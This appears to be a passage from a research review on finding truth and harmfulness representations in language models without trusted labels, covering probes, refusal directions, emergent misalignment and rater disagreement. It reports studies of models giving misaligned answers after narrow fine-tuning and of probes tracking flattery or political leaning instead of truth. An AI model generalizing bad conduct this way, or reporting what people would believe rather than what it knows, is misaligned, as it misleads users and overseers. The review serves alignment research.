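They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of answers by which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on those labels then guided reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so a mistake it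 shared with the ICM-trained assistant would not have lowered that assistant's score. When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models directly, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

This is some of the best evidence that pretraining makes broad ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness salient, but it doesn't extend to every preference a developer might have. Wen and colleagues made up a rule that the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun wasn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. ICM may be just as unable to find a company's particular policy on borderline requests.

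### How much of the success came from the benchmark

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods come close to ICM. They put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which shows the model the format of the task and little else. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. Repeatedly feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

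With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 more points, but the unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. They explain the difference by saying that a large set of correct labels teaches a model something new, while unsupervised methods only draw out what it already knows.

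They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. A developer without trusted labels wouldn't know when to stop the search.

The misconceptions benchmark matters most for honesty because it tests the truth directly against false beliefs. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the contradiction check on this benchmark used the true labels. It required two answers to the same question to share a label if they were both true or both false, and to have different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London and Saint Petersburg. If the model recognizes that London is wrong, the check forces it to reject Saint Petersburg too. This leak probably explains only part of the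 result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the check. The experiment still suggests that truth can be more salient than popular error in a large model, but less strongly than the 90.9% result implies.

### Flattery, politics and arithmetic

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when other features are more salient than truth. Their methods included CCS, probes trained on easy questions, prompts that reuse the model's own predictions, and several combinations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a cue that favored one of the two at random:

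- A line in the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- The solution had extra exclamation points and other punctuation. Most methods changed by less than 5 points.
- The solution was in the past or future tense. Most changed by less than 2.

The cue closest to sycophancy did the most damage, though it carried no information about which solution was right. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

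They also used real political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When they asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, the methods mostly found political leaning. When they asked whether it was factually correct, nearly all the methods still matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, when they asked which news comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

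A developer who read only the prompt would think that a probe for left-wing statements measured truth. The probe would also pass the negation test, as long as it consistently gave opposite answers to "this is correct" and "this is not correct".

Some claims have no correct answer for a method to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted confident scores on the mathematics and scores near the middle for the values. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics when the two kinds of claim were equally common. If $G$ and $P$ are the scores for mathematics and politics, and $X$ is the equal mixture of both, the measure is

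$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} .$$

This measure is near 100% when the political scores are all close to the mathematics average, and 50% when both sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. If the two averages are equal, even a result of 60% means the standard deviation of the political scores is 82% of that of the mathematics scores.

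Low scores had two causes. Some probes had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which pushed the two averages apart. Others treated value claims as ordinary facts. Canavan and colleagues report in a post about the study that the method that reuses the model's own predictions marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent and easy to predict from one another, so measuring mutual predictability doesn't reveal that they express a political position.

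These results count against compatibility as a way to find truth when the data contains flattery or politics. They come from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. A larger model might represent truth more prominently, but also people's opinions.

### What a human would believe

The professor's opinion was easy to find because the researchers had put it in the prompt. Christiano and colleagues worry that a search for truth could instead find what people would believe, even when nobody adds this to the prompt. Representing what people would believe is useful for a model trained on human writing. It also passes the same tests as truth, since people who accept a claim usually reject its negation, and some of their beliefs predict others.

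A student that reports what people would believe is the human simulator from the opening section. If the human labels contain mistakes, it fits them better than an honest student does, and if they don't, both students fit them equally well.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would favor a student that reports the truth over one that copies an ordinary observer. They test each proposal by searching for any case, however unusual, where it fails. In their example of an AI guarding a diamond, one proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching the footage. The operator knows which trick the footage hides, so they can label it correctly when the observers can't. A student that copies an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong.

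But the student could instead copy an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That student would match the operator's labels and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but training may discover useful facts faster than any assistant can explain them. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough in the worst case, and that training must also favor the honest student in some other way.

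The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one such idea, rewarding answers that vary with the AI's internal state. A student that relies only on the footage would ignore much of that state. The counterexample is a student that uses the state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary as much as the reward requires without reporting what the AI knows.

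These counterexamples show that failure is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a student trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly. The AI has already worked out what is happening in order to predict the footage, and putting this into words may be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning.

### Labels that separate truth from belief

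In an early reply to the problem of rival features, Burns suggested that few of them would resemble truth, so people could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

A few trusted labels might be enough to pick out the right candidate, even from a long list. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, twenty labels can reduce a million candidates to one. But the labels have to cover questions on which the candidates disagree. If popular belief is right on 98% of the questions people ask a chat service, only about four of two hundred trusted labels on random questions would contradict it, whereas all two hundred would if the questions were about common misconceptions.

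Real probes make mistakes, but a few labels on questions where truth and popular belief differ are still enough to compare two probes. Suppose one probe matches the truth 85% of the time and another matches popular belief 85% of the time. On these questions, the first is right 85% of the time and the second only 15%. If their mistakes are independent, the second probe has less than a 0.1% chance of doing as well as the first on ten such questions.

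This rules out the beliefs of the average person, but not those of the best-informed person. That person is right about every question anybody can label, so no trusted label can distinguish their beliefs from the truth. It is still unknown whether models represent such a person prominently enough for a probe to find, and this matters most for systems that have knowledge no person has.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers some encouraging evidence. It fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, so the models represented the truth internally even when their output was wrong. The best method was a probe trained on labeled contrast pairs. But the errors were artificial and added late in training. Human misconceptions appear throughout the text a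 model learns from, so they may be much harder for a probe to separate from the truth.

*Easy-to-hard training* uses trusted labels for easy questions, in the hope that the student will apply the same concept to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran harmful software. Nearly all the examples available in practice would be safe, so they trained the unsupervised methods on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. None of these methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on numbers, which didn't use these sets, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

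The better result is surprisingly good for a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers. But it may not reflect harmfulness alone, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and no commands in the harmful ones. On the political statements, the same kind of probe followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. Truth directions often fail to carry over between subjects, so correct labels on numbers may be of little help in choosing a direction for politics.

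Canavan and colleagues combined the two approaches, hoping that unsupervised methods would find the concepts that are salient in the hard questions and that the easy labels would show which one was truth. One combination trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary loss for the easy ones. Another used many directions, with more weight on those that did well on the easy questions. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions got about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

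The combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. Combining the directions in which the activations varied most avoided the mistake on political statements, where nearly every other method failed, but it still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness in the news comments. So a few easy labels can sometimes pick out truth among more salient features, but a developer can't tell from the easy questions whether they have.

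Trusted labels on the hard questions would reveal the failure, but the method is most useful where such labels are missing. The chat service could at least have its specialists judge some answers that flatter the user, repeat a popular mistake or take a political side. If a probe classifies the false ones as true, it has found something other than truth.

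## Harmlessness: whether harmful requests share one representation

Suppose somebody asks an assistant how to get into a neighbor's email account. The assistant may separately represent that the request is harmful, that it is going to refuse, and, if it helps anyway, that its own conduct is bad. In clear cases all three occur together, so a probe trained on any of them can look like a probe for harm. A student that sorts a chat service's messages needs a representation of harm itself. If it relies on the model's tendency to refuse, it will repeat the model's wrong refusals.

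### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that chat models accept and harmless requests that they refuse. They recorded the models' activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that chat software adds. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, accepted harmful requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless requests lay closer to refused harmful ones. So the activations group requests by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt.

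Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model uses the harm signal by adding a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. When they pushed the activations of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only encouraged refusal would have favored "No", so this one appears to affect the model's judgment of harm.

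Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This result is harder to interpret, because the model could answer "No" either because its judgment hadn't changed or because the push made refusal words more likely in general. One of the researchers accepted in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction may be shallow and mostly elicit such words.

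*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also finds different directions for harm and refusal, in a model that handles English and several Indic languages. A probe could identify the language of a text 99.6% of the time in the first layer but only 40% of the time in the eleventh, where guessing would give 17%. The harm signal peaks in these middle layers, where the activations carry much less information about language. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is largest in later layers, and its cosine with the harm direction is at most 0.10. However, the harm signal in this model is weak even at its peak, where the average scores of harmful and harmless requests are only 0.95 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, that gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

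A small cosine proves little by itself, since two truth probes at nearly right angles can still rank real statements the same way. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found the same for harm. In four chat models, directions learned from the words of the request and from the end of the prompt were about 73 degrees apart, but each separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other's activations. Clear cases can't distinguish the two directions, because the models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and accept the harmless ones. The mishandled requests that Zhao and colleagues used are therefore better evidence than the angles.

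### One refusal direction, then several

The study that made refusal directions well known was Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Their direction is the difference between two averages. If $h(x)$ is the model's activation vector for request $x$, $H$ a set of harmful requests and $B$ a set of harmless ones, then

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x) .$$

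They reported that this one direction governs whether a chat model refuses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimization instead of averaging and found many. Some of them form a *concept cone*, which contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k , \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 ,$$

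of $k$ basis directions $b_i$, except zero. With two basis directions the cone is a wedge, like a slice of pie, and every direction inside it affects refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles can still influence each other when somebody changes one of them. They therefore defined a stricter kind of independence that accounts for such effects, and still found several independent directions.

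Part of this variety may arise because models refuse for different reasons. Chat models decline to explain how to make a weapon, and many also decline to reveal the hidden instructions their developer gave them. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared these two kinds of request in the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They fitted one direction separating harmful requests from ordinary questions and another separating questions about the model itself from ordinary questions. The harmful-request direction had a cosine of 0.68 with a single direction of the type Arditi and colleagues described, compared with 0.24 for the self-reference direction.

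Both directions separated their groups perfectly, but Khindkar and Povarova point out that this was automatic. With only ten prompts of each kind in 3,584 dimensions, a linear classifier can divide the prompts in almost any way.

The direction from ordinary questions to harmful requests and the direction from ordinary questions to questions about the model had a cosine of 0.25. This isn't good evidence of a shared component, even though random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, because both directions start from the same ordinary questions. If three groups are equally far from one another, the directions from one group's average to the other two meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. Comparing the two groups directly is more informative, and the model doesn't appear to represent everything it refuses as one group. On a line fitted to separate harmful requests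 from questions about the model, harmful requests averaged +81, questions about the model −78, and ordinary questions +3.

### The same direction in other languages

A translation of a harmful request is a natural neighbor for expansion because it has the same true label but none of the same words. A rater with a list of forbidden English words would miss a Thai translation. Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025).

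But the two groups of prompts were less distinct outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the *silhouette score*, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 0 means the other group is just as close, and 0.5 means it is twice as far away.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
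| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues blame this weaker separation for failures to refuse in other languages. The Yoruba results don't fit that explanation well, because Llama's separation score is higher for Yoruba than for German, although the model refuses harmful requests much less reliably in Yoruba. The scores come from the layer that best predicts refusal, so they may be weak evidence of whether the model recognized the harm.

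Parallel directions are encouraging for expansion. A student that learned from correct English labels would have a good chance of ranking Thai requests correctly, though it might need a different threshold. But the experiment used chat models already trained to refuse, so it doesn't show how much of the shared direction came from unlabeled text.

### Kinds of harm

Harm covers very different things, from violence to publishing somebody's address. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) represents harmfulness using the directions of many narrower concepts. These directions lie in a low-dimensional subspace with one dominant direction. A model can therefore have both a general representation of harm and separate representations of its kinds.

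*Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, by Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, tracked seven categories of harm across 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chat model. The categories never merged into a single direction. Drug crime, financial crime, other non-violent crime and violence stayed close together. Privacy violations were the clearest outlier, with hate speech and discrimination in between. These relations changed most early in pretraining and stayed fairly stable afterward. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm when the developers first trained the model to follow instructions.

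If the tired rater judges threats well but often misses messages that expose private information, a student would have to apply what it learns about threats to those messages. The distance between the two directions makes that less likely to work, although the researchers didn't test whether a direction found for one category works on another.

An attempt to find a direction for toxicity failed. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, adapted the cone method to simple true and false statements and found cones of up to five dimensions in some models. They then tried ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. They computed one candidate direction from the average activations for the two kinds of phrase and another from the difference between two models, one that writes toxic text and one that doesn't. When they tested these directions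 by changing a model's activations, one made the output unintelligible and the other didn't get the model to write anything toxic.

This result is weak evidence against a toxicity direction. The test depends on what a model will write, so it doesn't separate toxicity from refusal. The method also failed to find a cone for whether a film review is positive, even though other researchers have found a linear representation of it. But the result shows that a large labeled data set doesn't guarantee a usable direction.

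### Bad behavior that spreads

A model's representation of a request as harmful is different from its representation of its own conduct as bad. Evidence about conduct comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly elsewhere. In the original experiment, researchers trained chat models on code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected this. The effect was modest in the openly available models, and the worst of them gave misaligned answers 6% of the time. Later researchers got stronger effects by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

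The rules "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly" fit such training data equally well. If models tend to learn the broader rule, that suggests they already represent many kinds of bad conduct as one thing. This could also help weak supervision, because correct labels on some kinds of conduct might generalize to other kinds in the same way.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. They searched for the narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using 29 learning-rate schedules. None clearly improved the model's general behavior without worsening its fit to the training data. The search covered one model and one data set, and no schedule penalized bad behavior outside finance,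 so a narrow solution may exist that this training did not favor.

Another of their experiments suggests that a shared idea of bad conduct doesn't explain all of the spread. They took chemistry questions from Stack Exchange and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers contain no bad behavior to generalize, so the models had probably lost some of their earlier safety training.

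Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful behavior spreads mostly to prompts similar to the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured each one's cosine distance from the average training prompt in the original chat model's activations. They then trained the model on bad behavior and scored its answers. Prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. This trend did not appear when they instead told a model to play an evil character, so the training didn't simply make the model adopt such a character.

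The correlation probably overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. For three of the four data sets, all but the insecure code, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from normal answers in models trained on different data:

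| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

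The row on unpopular tastes is the most surprising. In that data set, the assistant says it likes harmless things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The direction for bad medical advice is closer to this data set's direction than to the direction for the same advice written as code. The two directions may be similar partly because both data sets are written as conversations. Changing only the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model's activations, its misalignment went up.

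*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to surface features. A few examples of good behavior seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that similar conversations share a representation of bad conduct, but it counts against a single representation that covers everything from medical advice to code. For expansion, this means correct labels may spread to similar cases and less to others. A supervisor's approval of bad answers in one area could spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on such answers may act more on refusal, which is shared across topics, than on harmfulness, which is more specific.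 In their experiments, training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm.

### What pretraining provides

Chat models have learned from many human judgments about harm, so their representations can't show what unlabeled data alone provides. Llorente-Saguer also tested *base models*, which have had only pretraining. The study covered four families of models with about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family had a base version, a chat version and a version that no longer refuses. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982. Within each family, the three versions differed in AUROC by no more than 0.013.

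The direction also worked on two collections of harmful requests that it wasn't fitted to. The averages were 0.975 or higher even against 250 safe prompts written to sound harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. That is encouraging for expansion, because a rater who reacts to alarming words gets those prompts wrong. A student that learned harm from the rater's correct labels would probably rank them correctly. But Llorente-Saguer fitted the direction to correct labels only, and a student also trained on the rater's mistakes might learn to detect alarming words instead of harm.

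Post-training sometimes moves the direction. Llorente-Saguer took the direction from each base model, applied it to the chat version and compared it with the chat version's own. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests caught when 1% of harmless ones raise a false alarm:

| Family | Angle between the directions | Caught by the chat model's own | Caught by the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
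| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 83% | 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 75% | 18% |

In three model families, the direction was already in roughly the same place after pretraining as in the chat model. In Gemma, the distinction remained, but in a different place.

High scores on a base model don't prove that it represents harm. In Llorente-Saguer's raw data, the harmful prompts all ended with a period and almost none of the harmless ones did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, but differences in wording remained. Maruyama and colleagues show that wording alone can produce high scores, since their probes scored very high even on an untrained model with random weights. When they had the test prompts rewritten in different words, some scores from early training snapshots fell from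 about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The untrained model scored near chance, and later snapshots improved fairly steadily, only when they compared harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same sentences.

That last comparison is the best evidence that pretraining itself builds a representation of harm, and it supports the hope that unlabeled text makes the distinction available to a student. The results on safe prompts that sound harmful also support this hope. But in every case, researchers used labels to find the direction. Llorente-Saguer's methods that used no labeled harmful prompts scored below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate. The direction in which harmless requests vary most was about 82 degrees from the harm direction, so the largest differences between harmless requests have little to do with harm.

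### Separable groups without a gap

A boundary between harmful and harmless requests fits the cluster assumption only if few requests lie near it. Curated data sets can't test this because their makers collected clear examples of each kind and left out most borderline requests.

Even the high AUROC implies less of a gap between harmful and harmless requests than it seems to. If their scores form two bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.982 puts the centers about 3 standard deviations apart. Under this assumption, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 74% of harmful requests. The observed average was 80%, so the approximation is reasonable. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the density of scores halfway between the centers is still about two thirds of the density at the peaks.

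Harmful requests are much rarer in practice than in a balanced benchmark. As their share falls, the peak for harmless requests grows and its slope covers the smaller peak. Below a share of about 20%, the dip between the two peaks disappears. At 1%, the scores form a single hump with a slightly heavier tail, and a learner looking for a sparse boundary along this direction would find none. The same probe would therefore pass the cluster test on a balanced benchmark but fail it on a chat service's real messages, even with the same AUROC on both.

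Plots by Wang and colleagues also give some direct evidence that the space between the groups isn't empty. The harmful prompts that models failed to refuse lay between the main groups of harmful and harmless prompts. They may lie there because the model was undecided about refusing, not because the harm was unclear, but these are the requests a student would need to place correctly.

When harmful messages are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags harmless messages. If one message in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 messages include 100 harmful ones. A probe that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms are correct. Llorente-Saguer found that ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at the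 same 1% false-alarm rate.

The evidence therefore weighs against the cluster assumption for rare harms and is inconclusive for common ones. A chat service could examine the distribution of scores across its own unfiltered messages without any labels. The specialists' two hundred trusted labels would then be most useful on messages near the threshold, if the specialists can agree on how to label them.

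## Safety ratings on which people disagree

The chat service's specialists might discuss a borderline message at length and still not agree on a label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured how much ordinary raters disagree about safety. They had more than a hundred people rate each conversation. Most projects use three to five, which makes it hard to tell a careless rating from a real difference of opinion.

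The researchers used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in the United States answered 16 questions about each one, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, the remaining 104 had each rated all 350 conversations. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

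*SimBench* (2025) reprints a conversation from the larger set that shows how little information raters may have. A person says they are fine, and the chatbot ends by telling them they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One rater could read this as polite, and another as dismissive of someone in distress.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.24 for the DICES ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the shares above, this score means that two random raters disagree about roughly 39% of conversations, compared with about 52% if their ratings were unrelated to the conversation.

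People's backgrounds explain only a little of this disagreement. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analyzed eight safety data sets, including the larger DICES set. They grouped raters' countries into cultural zones, based on a worldwide survey of values. In six data sets, the zone helped predict ratings even after they accounted for demographics such as age and gender. But culture and demographics each reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average. Still, Saakyan and colleagues estimate that raters chosen without regard to culture would rate about 10% of items as safe even though people from some culture consider them unsafe.

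AI raters also disagree with each other about safety. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI raters gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the examples in a safety data set.

### What counts as doing better

If people disagree about the right label, a developer has to choose a standard before asking whether a student surpasses its supervisor. The easiest standard to meet is the majority opinion of a large group. Suppose 60% of all raters consider a reply safe. A single rater then matches the majority 60% of the time, and a vote among three raters matches it about 65% of the time. A student that learns from ratings of many similar replies could almost always match the majority, so it would surpass a typical rater, but only at predicting what most raters think.

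The majority also depends on who is in the group. Suppose 60% of one community and 40% of another consider a reply unsafe. If the first community supplies 70% of the raters, 54% of the ratings are "unsafe". If it supplies 30%, only 46% are, so the correct label changes even though opinion within each community stays the same.

A more demanding standard is the judgment of people who have thought harder about the question. For the 350 DICES conversations, a safety expert chose each label and five others checked it. These labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. A student that predicted the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore match the expert labels only 66% of the time, however many crowd ratings it learned from. Because the experts were usually stricter when the two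 disagreed, flagging a reply when only a third of raters object might close part of the gap, and a few expert labels would be enough to test this.

It's less clear that the experts were right. They also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may reflect company policy as much as careful thought. Experts can also disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes this to their different frameworks, which more discussion might not reconcile.

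If moral facts exist, the crowd and the experts could both be wrong about some replies. A student could then surpass everyone, but nobody could measure it, because every trusted label comes from a person.

A student could also predict the disagreement, for example by estimating that 60% of people would consider a reply safe. This would avoid the overconfidence that methods without labels showed on political claims. The student could even predict each person's verdict separately. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, many chosen to divide opinion, and found that personalized predictions were significantly more accurate. If the goal is to predict individual verdicts, a rating that goes against the majority may be correct information about the person who gave it.

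### The same words from different people

A nurse, a novelist, a worried parent and a would-be poisoner could all ask an assistant, "How much of this painkiller would kill an adult?" A classifier given only the text has to give all of them the same label. If 95% of the people who ask are harmless, the most accurate label is "harmless", which is wrong about every dangerous person. The cluster assumption requires similar messages to share a label, and it fails here because the correct label for identical messages depends on who sent them.

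The service could instead label whether to answer. If answering a dangerous person does more than 19 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, the service should refuse everybody. Otherwise it should answer. The question then has one right label again, but that label depends on who is asking and how much damage each mistake does, and neither can be determined from the question's wording. On a website for nurses, the same question could have the opposite label.

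*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers improve when they also receive a person's description of what the asker intends. If the people who wrote these descriptions saw only the prompt, they could point out clues in it but couldn't supply facts it lacked. Earlier messages or a verified profession would add such facts. An unverified profession adds less, because someone planning a poisoning can claim to be a nurse.

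### Whether the label or the text comes first

Even when the text contains clues to the label, unlabeled text won't necessarily help a student find them. The opening section's argument that this depends on the direction of cause and effect comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). The paper assumes that a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect.

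Suppose every message has a severity from 0 to 10, and raters object to messages above a certain level. The message causes the raters' verdict. A learner can tell from a million unlabeled messages how common a severity of 7 is, but not whether raters start objecting at 6 or at 8.

Handwriting works the other way. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention causes the marks on the page. If $y$ is the intended digit and $x$ the image, the unlabeled images follow the mixture

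$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,p(x\mid y), \qquad\text{and the learner wants}\qquad P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p(x)} .$$

Both formulas contain the same terms, so the distribution of images can provide information about the labels, as it does when each digit forms its own cluster.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked their prediction against other researchers' published results. For tasks with numerical labels, unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven data sets where the label was a cause of the inputs, and made little difference on most of the nine where the inputs caused the label. On 26 classification data sets, training a model on its own guesses helped on several, but not significantly on any of the three where the inputs caused the label. These are small numbers, and the researchers judged the causal direction of each data set themselves. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022)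 later cited similar results for language.

None of these works discusses honesty, but the argument applies to deception as it did to threats in the opening section. A scammer decides to deceive before writing, and that decision may lead them to include false urgency or a request for money. A rater judges the message after it is written, too late to shape it. Unlabeled messages should therefore help more with detecting an intent to deceive than with predicting what raters will find offensive.

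The favorable direction does not guarantee success, however. Intent is one of many causes of a text, and language, topic and dialect usually affect more of the words. Deceivers also try to write what an honest person would write, which removes some of the traces of their intent that a student could find.

Unlabeled data may help even in the unfavorable direction, because the central assumption often fails for verdicts. Schölkopf and colleagues consider that assumption plausible for a natural mechanism "that does not care what we feed into it", but people who write messages care how others judge them. If users know that a certain word gets messages removed, they misspell it, so the unlabeled messages contain evidence of the moderators' rules. Writers and raters may also have learned the same manners. The text and the verdict would then share a cause, and the argument allows unlabeled data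 to help in that case.

Ordinary text also records the effects of people's judgments. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) explains that unlabeled causes can become useful when the learner also sees further effects of the missing label. Online discussions contain insults followed by angry replies, so a language model can learn what offends people during pretraining, without formal ratings. This may partly explain why models already have a broad idea of harmlessness that weak labels can elicit.

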